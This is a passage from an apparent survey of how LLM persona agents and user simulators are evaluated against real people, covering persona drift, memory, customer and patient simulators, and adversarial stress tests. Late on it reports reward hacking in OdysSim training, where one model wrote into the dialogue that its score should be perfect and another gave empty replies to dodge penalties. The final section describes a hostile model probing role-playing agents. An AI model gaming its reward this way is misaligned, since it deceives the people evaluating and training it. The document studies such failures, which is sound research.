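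Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models used information about the individual. Qwen3-235B's F1 score was 0.26 with the user's own history and 0.12 with either no history or somebody else's. For 66 users with very long histories, expanding the prompt from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens to include more history brought no consistent improvement. With Qwen3-235B, summarising older activity raised the average F1 score for yes-or-no predictions from 21.1 to 24.3, while retrieving similar past events lowered it to 20.4.

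The models' most common error was predicting too much activity. In one case, a man over 50 watched a whole video about stone-ground flour and came across a bag of it in the shop about three hours later. Nine of the 11 models predicted that he would add it to his basket, but he didn't. In customer service conversations, the simulated users were also more polite than the real ones.

The models also made different users too similar. Chen and colleagues described each user by how often they took each of 19 actions, then measured the distance between users and the distance between parts of one user's record. Dividing the first by the second, as in *THEATRON*'s ratio, gives about 3.4 for real people and 1.1 to 1.4 for simulated ones. These figures are not comparable with the ratios for investors, because the distances measure different things, but data from real people can provide a target for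 such a ratio. An agent can also overshoot that target, as Harry and Feng's overly consistent agents did.

### What matching past actions proves

A good score on a test like this shows that the model can use a person's record to predict what they do next. That conclusion requires the comparison with another user's history, because a model can make many correct predictions just from what people usually do.

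The score does not show that an agent could act as the person for three months. OmniBehavior supplies the user's real history before every prediction, so a wrong prediction does not affect later ones. If an agent acting on its own bought flour that the real man didn't want, the purchase would enter its history and could make similar purchases more likely.

The test is also limited to situations that occurred. A real librarian's diary might help an agent predict that she will volunteer next Tuesday, but it does not record whether she would still volunteer if a library van replaced her branch. Testing a prediction about the van requires an experiment or a later change in her circumstances.

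### Chains of social episodes

In a simulation, an agent's actions can affect what happens to it later, but there is usually no real person's record to compare them with. Goel and Zhu (2025), in *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, put pairs of characters through 40 social episodes in a row, such as choosing a film or asking for a donation, and each character had a private goal in every episode. GPT-4 rated each character from 0 to 10 on believability and on success in reaching its goal.

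GPT-4 gave overly high believability ratings late in the chains, so Goel and Zhu added a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating sentences or taking on the other character's personality:

believability = initial rating − 5 × number of faults, with a minimum of 0

Two faults are therefore enough to reduce a perfect rating to zero. One fault on the checklist is continuing to talk after both characters have reached their goals. Real friends often do this, so the checklist may make some realistic conversations look unbelievable.

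The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all long out of date. When they received full transcripts of the earlier episodes, both scores fell as the chain grew longer. The agents confused their current goals with old ones and sometimes mixed up their identities. Goel and Zhu then replaced each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words, covering what had happened, which negotiating tactics had worked and what the agent had learned about the other character. With these summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini kept near-perfect scores throughout, and Llama's scores fell less than before.

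However, the agents could do well in most of these episodes without remembering anything. The researchers therefore wrote five harder ones that depended on earlier events. In one, two friends were setting off on a road trip, and one wanted to share the driving with the other, who had been hesitant to drive on their last trip. The agents remained believable, but their scores for reaching their goals dropped sharply. GPT-4o scored 6.9 with summaries and 5.9 with no memory, so the summaries helped only a little.

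People who played the same episodes with an AI partner kept high scores, including in the harder ones. One player learned in episode 15 that a friend was a graphic designer with a lot of drawings to finish. In episode 44, this player needed to borrow $3,000 and offered to help with the drawings in return. The friend, a character who usually offered $500, agreed to pay $2,000.

The comparison shows that these agents made poor use of what they had learned, even while they seemed believable. But reaching goals is a measure of social skill more than of faithfulness to a persona. A realistic Joan would sometimes be refused a favour because she had been rude to the neighbour she was asking.

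## Telling believable change from drift

People change their minds, forget things and act out of character, so a test that counts every departure from the starting persona as an error penalises realistic behaviour. If the test accepts every change, however, it can't detect drift. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a design for agents whose personas can develop, argues that such a system needs to specify which events justify a lasting change and how they should change the character.

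An evaluator can judge a change by four criteria:

- Something the agent experienced caused it. Rerunning the simulation without that event is the most direct check.
- Its size and speed are plausible for that cause.
- It lasts into later sessions and different company, unless it was only a mood or a lapse.
- People in similar circumstances change in a similar way, which an evaluator can check only with data from people.

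### Three changes in Joan

In the first week, Joan opposes closing the library. In the second, she reads a surveyor's report on the roof and tries the mobile library that would replace the branch, and by the third she grudgingly accepts the closure. This change looks believable, and the evaluator can test it. In runs without these experiences, Joan should still oppose the closure. In runs with them, she should keep her new view even among neighbours who want to save the branch. If she gives way within one conversation because a neighbour mentions flood repairs, a trained tendency to please is the more likely explanation. The evaluator could also give real librarians the same report and see how many change their minds. Refusing to change her mind can also be unrealistic, since the models in *HugAgent* erred mainly by predicting that people's views would stay the same.

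Over the same three weeks, Joan becomes patient with everybody. Nothing in her memory explains this, and it happens whatever events the simulation includes, so it is drift. If a neighbour had nursed her through flu, that might explain why she is gentler with the neighbour, but not why she now lets strangers waste her time. A believable change needs a cause that explains how far it spreads as well as how it began.

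Joan also forgets the time of her neighbour's eye appointment. She made the promise two weeks earlier, so a real person might well forget the time and phone to check. It would be less believable if she denied making the promise after her neighbour described the conversation, or if she forgot her late husband's name. When an agent forgets something, the evaluator should usually check whether a reminder helps it remember, rather than whether the change lasts.

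### How agents change after life events

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, compared personality changes in agents with those found in long-term studies of people. They gave 11 models 100 personas, balanced by gender, region and personality. Each persona filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, read about one of 11 life events (such as a divorce or a promotion), wrote a reflection on it and filled in the questionnaire again. The researchers used the human studies to set the expected direction of change for 27 combinations of event and trait.

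The events did cause changes. In a follow-up with eight models, trait scores moved by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points on a five-point scale when nothing had happened between the questionnaires, and by 0.100 to 0.237 after an event and a reflection. But the changes matched the events poorly. Traits with no established link to an event moved about as often as traits with one. The agents' usual direction of change matched people's in 14 of the 27 combinations and was the opposite in the other 13, about what chance would produce.

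Every model got the effect of retirement wrong. People tend to become less conscientious after they retire, but in the typical model 64% of the personas became more conscientious and 7% became less so. An agent that played Joan through her last month at work and her first month at home would probably become more orderly, which would be unrealistic even though the change had a clear cause.

The study also reports that only 11 to 16% of the agents' changes were of human size, defined as 0.035 to 0.14 points in the expected direction. This finding is weaker than it looks because the range describes average changes across many people, but the researchers applied it to one persona at a time, and individuals vary much more than averages do. Even if individual people's changes had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, about 14% of them would fall within the range. Trait scores on the questionnaire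 also change in steps of 0.1 to 0.125 points, so only a change of exactly one step can count as human-sized.

After only three unrelated turns of conversation, 63 to 85% of the clear changes still pointed in the same direction. But these changes barely affected what the agents chose to do. For example, Joan might report being more anxious after a burglary and still leave her door unlocked. Correlations between changes in trait scores and changes in decisions across ten scenarios ranged from 0.003 to 0.105.

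The software around a model can affect its measured personality more than the situation it is told about. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured models' personalities before and after telling them that they were in a particular place or had experienced a life event. On its own, the older model GPT-4o-mini typically lost about 2 points of conscientiousness in settings such as homes and restaurants, on a scale with a maximum of 60. When the same model ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building agents, it lost nearly 20 points in several places, a larger change than most people would show from being in a different place.

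### MicroVerse and agents that rewrite their identities

The researchers in these experiments inferred change from questionnaires. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead let agents edit their own identities and recorded the edits. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where every turn uses up some of each agent's water and an agent that runs out dies. The personas range from a teacher searching for her lost pupils to a raider who robs people at spearpoint.

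Each agent has two identity records, which list its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The original, called a "soul file", never changes. The current identity starts as a copy, and the agent can revise it only during reflection. As in Park and colleagues' town, reflection begins when an importance threshold is reached. The prompt then includes both records and a selection of important memories, with instructions to revise the identity only if these experiences have genuinely changed the agent and a note that most reflections change nothing. Afterwards, software compares the moral boundaries in the two records and counts additions and removals, treating close rewordings as the same boundary.

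In a pilot of nine runs lasting up to 300 turns, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The most common subject was self-deception, with 27 boundaries (24%). Sela, the teacher, added "I will not lie to myself about why I am afraid". Hale, a self-interested water trader, revised his identity five times in one run and eventually described himself as "capable of self-deception". He died before reflecting at all in six of his nine runs, so the pilot provides little evidence about how agents that die early might have changed.

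A separate experiment varied the reflection threshold, with one 40-turn run at each setting.

| Reflection threshold | Agents that revised their identity | Average turn of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 |

A higher threshold gives agents fewer chances to revise, so this result is largely mechanical. It still matters to evaluators, because a difference in thresholds alone could make one simulation's characters appear more changeable than another's. The ruthless agents gained a net two boundaries that protected others at thresholds of 40 and 80, and none at 150. These numbers are too small to show whether the threshold affects the direction of change.

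### Why MicroVerse needs a no-persona control

A selfish character may resolve to stop deceiving himself because he has learned from hardship, but the resolution could also come from the prompt or the model's training. The prompt shows the agent two versions of itself, which may suggest that it ought to have changed. Training the model to be helpful and harmless may pull a selfish or ruthless character back towards the model's default and encourage the language of honest self-examination.

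A no-persona control would put the same model through the same desert and reflections without assigning it a moral profile. If those agents resolved about as often not to deceive themselves, the boundaries would probably reflect the model's habits or the setting rather than Sela's or Hale's development. If they rarely did so, the personas would be a more likely source. Ng and colleagues have not run this control, so they cannot tell adaptation from trained habits.

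The control alone would not isolate the effect of scarcity, which also requires a version with plenty of water, or the effect of the prompt, which requires a version that hides the original identity during reflection. The existing data do not clearly show that scarcity caused the changes. In the one set of runs that the researchers report in detail, nine of 25 agents changed their boundaries when water cost least, compared with four at each of the two higher costs. Three agents survived at the lowest cost and none at the others, so differences in survival may explain why more agents changed their boundaries at the lowest cost.

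The study also does not show whether the changes affected behaviour. The simulation does not stop agents from breaking their boundaries, so researchers could check whether Hale acted differently after each revision. Ng and colleagues propose such checks but have not done them.

### Changes that should happen and changes that should not

*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures when agents fail to change as well as when they change without reason. In its simulation of everyday life, each character's background, personality, habits and long-term aspiration stay fixed. Goals, plans, interests, relationships and knowledge can change, but a character learns about an event only when it becomes visible to them. According to Gong and colleagues, *Beyond Static Persona Consistency* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for long role-play, between a stable identity and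 an adaptive state that depends on what has happened. Qi and colleagues call this approach dynamic persona coherence. Under it, Joan's bluntness would be part of her identity, and her plans for Thursday would be part of her adaptive state.

E2Sim also lets characters' actions fail, which gives them reasons to change. In early trials, the model kept producing successful outcomes, so characters finished long projects implausibly fast. The software now has the model write several possible courses of action, from good to bad, and picks one at random. A judge then decides whether the action can happen under the circumstances. In a later test, 49% of actions did not go as stated with the random choice, compared with 19% without it.

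To evaluate the characters, a model judge looks at four aspects of each one: communication style, behaviour, goals and interests. After an event, it decides whether each aspect should stay the same, may change or should change. It then decides separately whether the actual change was absent, minor or material. Three error rates follow:

unsupported drift = material changes where the aspect should have stayed the same ÷ all cases where it should have stayed the same

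missed adaptation = absent or minor changes where the aspect should have changed ÷ all cases where it should have changed

spillover = events followed by an unjustified change in an unrelated aspect ÷ all events assessed

Joan would show missed adaptation if she read the surveyor's report and carried on as though she had never seen it, and spillover if the report made her lose interest in books. The missed adaptation rate checks only the size of a change, so it would not penalise Joan for reacting in the wrong direction.

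Gong and colleagues simulated ten characters for 60 days, with six periods a day. They compared E2Sim with four simpler methods in which the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the characters' actions directly.

| Measure | E2Sim | Four simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that nearly repeat earlier ones | 22.3% | 60.5 to 73.5% |
| Missed adaptation | 27.4% | 29.1 to 35.6% |
| Spillover | 54.0% | 47.2 to 56.2% |
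| Overall consistency with the character's history, from 0 to 100 | 52.1 | 47.8 to 56.5 |

E2Sim clearly reduced repetition, but its consistency was unremarkable. The method with the most repetition scored highest on consistency. In a 14-day continuation of the simulation, consistency rose from 53.6 to 58.5 when characters could not form new goals, but by the second week they had no active project 30% of the time, compared with 1% in the full version. A character who starts nothing new has fewer opportunities to be inconsistent, so evaluators need to report repetition alongside consistency.

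Gong and colleagues ran each method only once, and the same model wrote and judged the actions. The error rates are also hard to interpret. For the most repetitive method, the judge found a material change in 61.5% of the cases where it had predicted none. Either the characters were erratic or the judge was too strict, and scoring real people's diaries the same way would help show which. The researchers state that their measures concern coherence within the simulated world, not resemblance to real people.

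### Whether agents forget as people do

Language models can usually recall anything still in their prompt, so they are poor at simulating human forgetting. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When asked to repeat a list of digits they had just seen, people recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model recalled lists of 20. Telling the models to imitate a human participant made no difference on this task, and reminding them that people have limited memories helped only a few.

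Limiting the memory itself worked better. The researchers had each model read the material and save notes in no more than four slots, because psychologists estimate that people can hold about four chunks of information in working memory. The model then answered from its notes alone. This brought scores much closer to people's on tasks with lists of digits, letters and words, but results were less consistent for questions about longer texts.

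Even when the models forgot about as much as people, they made different mistakes. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models reminded of human limits and 94% for models with four slots. The reminded models often repeated the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle, while the four-slot models often left off the end. Neither pattern was common among people.

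Perfect recall is a problem when an agent is meant to predict what people will remember. In a further experiment, 100 people each read a version of a fictional biography and then answered questions about it from memory. Some versions repeated the important facts, and others added irrelevant ones. Leading models without memory limits predicted that students would answer every question correctly, so they could not help a teacher choose between versions. With memory limited to four slots, the best model, the small and much older Llama 3 8B, identified which of two texts people remembered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The limit did not consistently improve other models. The council would have the same problem if it tested a notice about new opening hours on Joan, because if she remembered every line, the test would not show that residents will turn up on the wrong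 day.

These tasks fitted into a single session of up to an hour, so they do not show how much Joan should forget in three weeks. Her memory store also fails differently from a person's memory because it keeps each record word for word. Joan either retrieves a conversation intact or misses it, whereas people often remember the gist after losing the details. An evaluator could ask Joan about the same conversation after a day, a week and three weeks, and compare how much she remembers and what mistakes she makes with the results for people asked at the same intervals.

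## Comparing simulated users with real users

A simulated customer who never forgets an order number makes a customer-service assistant's job easier than a real customer would. Developers test assistants with user simulators because real customers are expensive and slow to recruit, never behave exactly the same way twice, and could be harmed by an unfinished system's mistakes. They test medical chatbots with simulated patients and tutoring systems with simulated students for similar reasons. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) includes a category for simulated students in a benchmark of human simulation.

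An unrealistic simulated user distorts a chatbot's test results because the user helps to steer the conversation. If a simulated patient lists every symptom in its first message, the test can't show whether the chatbot asks the right questions. A simulated student who understands every explanation makes a confusing tutor look clear. Some developers also train assistants on conversations with simulated users, and the assistants can learn to depend on help that real users don't give.

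### Putting people in the simulator's place

An evaluator can check a user simulator by replacing it with real people and keeping everything else the same. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service assistants. "Sim2Real" is a robotics term for the difference between simulation and the real world.

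The test has 165 tasks, such as returning an air purifier or changing a flight. The customer receives written instructions, while the assistant has a database, software tools and company rules to follow. Software then checks whether the database is in the right state. The researchers recruited 451 American adults to play the customers, three for each task, and had 31 models play the same customers. The assistant always ran on GPT-5.2. The people then rated the assistant in a survey, and models rated it too.

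The researchers compared the simulators with people on four dimensions of behaviour:

- Communication style covers how long, varied and polite the customer's messages are.
- Information pattern covers how much the customer reveals and how early.
- Clarification covers how often the customer expresses doubt or certainty, asks questions or pushes back.
- Error reaction covers how often the customer shows emotion, accuses the assistant or tries a different approach.

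Software counts the features of each dimension with word lists and text patterns. It then compares the simulator's rate with people's rate:

feature score = 100 × 2 × the smaller rate ÷ (simulator's rate + people's rate)

The score for a dimension is the average of its feature scores. Two further measures cover outcomes and ratings. For outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the assistant's success rates:

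calibration error = sum over levels of (share of tasks × gap between success with the simulator and success with people)

The ratings score is 100 × (1 − d), where d is the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's ratings and people's. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six parts, with the calibration error converted to 100 × (1 − error).

| Source of the customers | Index | Calibration error | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings |
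|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 0.081 | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 0.119 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 0.172 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 0.096 | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 |
| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 0.140 | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.101 | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 |

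The best of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The target is 92.7, the score the researchers got when they compared the groups of human participants with one another. The simulators were furthest from people in communication style, where the highest score was 60.8.

### How an average hides opposite errors

One of the clarification features is hedging, such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". People hedged in 7.3% of their turns and GPT-4o in 14.6%, so GPT-4o's feature score is:

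100 × 2 × 7.3 ÷ (14.6 + 7.3) = 67

UserLM-8B, a small model trained to write like a chatbot user, hedged in only 3.0% of turns. The table also includes a mixture in which each model plays half of the customers and writes the same number of turns.

| Source of the customers | Turns with hedging | Feature score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.3% | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 67 |
| UserLM-8B | 3.0% | 58 |
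| Half GPT-4o, half UserLM-8B | 8.8% | 91 |

The two models get similar scores, although one hedges too much and the other too little. A mixture of the two looks almost human, even though none of its simulated customers hedges at the human rate. A single simulator could produce the same result by making some customers far too hesitant and others far too certain.

The overall index can also hide differences between its parts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was 0.081, the same as for people, but its index was only 60.3. The assistant succeeded about as often as it should have, but the simulated customers behaved quite differently from real ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

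### Why simulated customers make the test too easy

Most of the simulators' errors made the assistant's job easier. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's.

When asked for identification in the air purifier task, the real user gave only a name and postcode, later couldn't say which order it was, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, explained everything in full sentences and finished in three turns. When the assistant pulled up the wrong flight booking, the real user kept repeating that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else for the assistant to do in the meantime.

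Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode". The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. A developer who trusted that simulator would expect the assistant to fail about 22% of the time, but it failed about 36% of the time with people. A real Joan might write "It's broken. I want my money back" and wait, leaving the assistant to find out what she had bought and when. An overly helpful simulated Joan would supply both facts at once.

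The measures of protest are rough because software counted emotional and accusing words in every turn, including turns that did not follow a mistake by the assistant. The participants were also acting, and people with their own money at stake might complain more. The researchers kept only the human conversations that a model judge had approved. In a check, the judge rejected six of 40 conversations that a researcher considered acceptable, so the filter may have removed some realistically careless customers.

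The success rate also doesn't measure customer satisfaction. Participants said that the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Participants couldn't see the database, so they may have been wrong about some of these. Asking a model to rate the conversations instead would not solve the problem. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task, but its ratings were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale for overall performance and 55% of the scale for likeness to a human.

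Simulators can also mislead developers about why an assistant fails. Seshadri and colleagues, who ran the shopping-assistant comparison described at the start, read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. The assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the real ones. Most of the real failures came from customers who misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the assistant's mistakes and might never teach it to notice when a customer is confused.

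Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants on a broad set of tasks, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the assistants rank in the same order with people as with the simulator, the simulator may be good enough for choosing between them, even if it overstates their success rates.

### Stronger models are not reliably better simulators

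Zhou and colleagues also compared the index with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Among OpenAI's GPT models, those with higher ratings tended to be better simulators, and the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Other model families showed no reliable trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

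*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, offers an explanation. Real customers are often vague, abrupt and annoyed, so training a model to be an agreeable assistant might make it worse at simulating them.

This probably explains much of the excessive politeness, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT models improved as simulators while also becoming better assistants. A simulator also needs some of the skills that assistant training teaches, such as following long instructions about what the customer wants. The four specialised simulators in the Sim2Real study scored only 46.9 to 67.2, and the assistant succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

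An experiment in *OdysSim* gives mixed evidence on whether assistant training does lasting damage. The researchers gave the same simulation training to two versions of the small model Qwen3-8B, one with assistant training and one without. The version with assistant training scored slightly higher on average across 23 simulation tasks (65.7 against 64.6) but lower on the customer-service index (71.4 against 75.4).

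Telling a model to act less like an assistant can correct one behaviour while making others worse. In the Sim2Real study, researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after mistakes. On 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But turns with hedging rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and displays of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The study tested only one such prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work.

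### Simulators represent some groups worse than others

A single simulator may also imitate some groups of real customers better than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White Americans who spoke Standard American English, Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and people in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 participants, and each person completed four of the 18 shopping tasks. The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34, with calibration error in percentage points.

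| Group | Assistant's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Across all ages in the United States, the assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The difference in success was statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. This difference was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

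A test with one simulator gives a single success rate, so it would hide that the assistant serves some customers worse than others. With AAVE speakers, the assistant took the right action with the wrong details, such as changing an order to the wrong item, in 39.0% of tasks, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The study can't show how much of this gap comes from dialect, because the two groups also differed in race. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, and the gap may be smaller with newer models.

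Adjusting the simulator's instructions reduced the calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 points for Kenya. If Joan's library served several communities, an evaluator would need real participants from each one, because adding a few demographic details to a prompt could make the simulation less accurate.

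### Simulated patients

In medicine, a simulated patient who is easier to help than a real one could make an unsafe chatbot look safe. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, had people work through medical scenarios with a chatbot's help, identifying relevant conditions and deciding what kind of care to seek. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of the person, running 300 conversations between the simulated patient and the same chatbots.

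The simulated patients did better than people on average, choosing the right kind of care 57.3% of the time and identifying relevant conditions 60.7% of the time. They also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

The simulated patients' results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 3 points higher, and the estimates for the other two chatbots were lower and less certain. The simulation could therefore mislead a developer about the chatbot's weak points as well as its overall safety.

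Many simulated patients are never compared with real ones. In *OpenHospital*, Liu and colleagues had a language model score their simulated patients' replies, which received 4.36 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.12 for fitting the persona. The simulated doctors who practised on these patients improved their diagnostic accuracy from 48.1% to 57.3%. Without tests on real consultations, nobody knows how much of this improvement comes from medical skill rather than familiarity with how these simulated patients answer.

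### Do trained simulators close the gap?

Newer simulators are trained on what people have written instead of just being told to act like a user. For *OdysSim*, Zhou and colleagues collected 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, including chatbot conversations and online discussions. They trained a small model on these, then used reinforcement learning to produce specialist models for 23 simulation tasks. Finally, they trained a single model, Osim-8B, on the specialists' best replies.

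The rewards also caused problems. When a model judge scored social skills, one specialist began inserting claims into the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. When another judge subtracted points for mistakes, the model gave empty replies such as "I'm fine", which left little room for mistakes. The researchers added a detector for the inserted claims and changed the scoring to stop the empty replies.

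Osim-8B scored 75.4 on the full User-Sim Index, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.1. Its reactions to the assistant resembled people's reactions (93.2) almost as closely as people's resembled one another's (93.5). However, its calibration error was 0.255, so the assistant's success rate with it was often a poor estimate of the success rate with real users.

For the most recent of these models, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (*MIMESIS*, October 2026) added data in which people explain why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They also trained the simulator in 13 awkward but ordinary behaviours, such as adding requirements halfway through or withholding an important criterion. Training in these behaviours raised the score from 73.9 to 80.2 on a five-part version of the index that leaves out the ratings.

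| Source of the customers | Style | Reaction | Calibration error | Five-part index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 91.8 |
| Osim-8B | 62.1 | 90.5 | 0.135 | 80.4 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 51.8 | 92.5 | 0.069 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 82.8 | 0.188 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1 | 60.5 | 0.208 | 69.3 |

Trained simulators therefore beat much larger general-purpose models in this comparison but remain more than 11 points below people. These scores also can't be compared directly with the earlier 76.0. Osim-8B's result in *OdysSim* is 76.4 without the ratings, and the same model scored 4 points higher here, a difference about as large as its lead over GPT-5.5.

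The low calibration error of MIMESIS-9B needs particular caution. Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the assistant, but the success rate they report for real customers, 63.6%, is identical to the figure for GPT-5.2 in the Sim2Real study. If the human conversations come from that study, GPT-5.5 should probably succeed more often than 63.6% with real people. A simulator that keeps GPT-5.5's success rate near 63.6% would then be more difficult than real customers.

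In a separate test, a model judge could still tell conversations with MIMESIS-9B from human ones about 89% of the time. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a simulator by rewarding it when a judge can't tell its reply from the real user's. In chats and Reddit discussions, this worked better than training the simulator to match the user's actual reply, according to both model judges and people.

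A simulator can also be judged by whether people prefer the assistant trained with it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a model that was only prompted to act as a user beat the original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58% of the time.

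Training an assistant with a larger simulator helped only when the simulator had been fine-tuned on data from people. On an automated test based on real requests, increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original assistant from 68% to 75%. With role-playing simulators of similar sizes, the win rate stayed between 60% and 63%. Phan and colleagues also trained better assistants with MIMESIS-9B than with GPT-5.5, but they tested the assistants only on other simulators, so it is unknown whether real users would notice the improvement.

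## How realism tests differ from tests under adversarial pressure

Real customers often add requirements halfway through, withhold details or lose their tempers, so a realistic test includes such people about as often as a business meets them. In an adversarial test, someone searches for inputs that make the agent fail and may try things that no ordinary user would think of.

| | Realism test | Adversarial test |
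|---|---|---|
| Question | How much does the agent's usual conduct differ from people's? | Can a tester with a given budget of time, attempts and information make the agent fail? |
| Choice of situations | A sample of ordinary situations, in the proportions in which they occur | Whatever the tester expects to cause a failure |
| Standard of success | The agent differs from people about as little as people differ from each other or from their own earlier answers | The agent never does certain things, which the evaluator lists in advance |
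| Statistic | Average difference from people, with a margin of error | Whether any attempt succeeded, and how many attempts it took |
| Conclusion | How the agent will usually behave in situations like those in the sample | After a failure, that a weakness exists. After no failure, only that this search did not find one |

### One break in 200 turns

Suppose that the agent playing Joan has a 0.5% chance of breaking character on any turn, for example by mentioning that it is a language model. It stays in character on 99.5% of turns, which looks excellent as an average. But if the turns are independent, the chance of at least one break in 200 turns is:

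1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.63, or about 63%

Whether this matters depends on the use. One odd remark in 200 turns would hardly affect a simulated town's vote on the library, but it could upset someone who has talked to Joan every evening for a month.

A short test would probably miss a break rate of 0.5% per turn, since an evaluator who checked 100 turns would have a 61% chance of seeing no breaks. It takes about 600 turns without a break to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%.

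The 63% also depends on the turns being independent, but breaks often cluster because a model tends to continue in the manner of its earlier replies. Suppose one ten-turn conversation in 100 contains five breaks and the other 99 contain none. The average is still 0.5% per turn, but the chance of at least one break in 20 such conversations is only 18%. Evaluators should therefore report the share of conversations that contain a break as well as the rate per turn.

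### Why a deliberate search is not random sampling

The calculation for 200 turns assumes nobody is trying to cause a break. Suppose one unusual kind of message makes Joan break character nine times out of ten, but ordinary visitors send it only once in 10,000 turns. These messages add 0.009 percentage points to her average break rate, and a random sample of 200 turns has about a 2% chance of including one. A tester who knows about this kind of message can send one on the first turn and has a 90% chance of making her break character.

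Testers who don't know about a failure in advance can still find it much faster than they would by chance, because they learn from each reply. If Joan hesitates when someone claims authority over her, the tester can pursue that approach and drop the others. The attempts are therefore not independent, and the share that succeed is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would cause the same failure. If a tester makes Joan break character in 40 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean she would do so in 40% of her conversations at the library.

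A good average score across ordinary situations also provides almost no information about how an agent will behave in the rarest ones, because the sample contains few or none of them.

### A stress test of three role-playing agents

*Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) tested a health assistant that must not diagnose, a customer service agent that must not share personal data, and a financial adviser that must not guarantee returns. All three agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B. A second copy of the model played a hostile user for ten turns and adapted each message to the agent's last reply.

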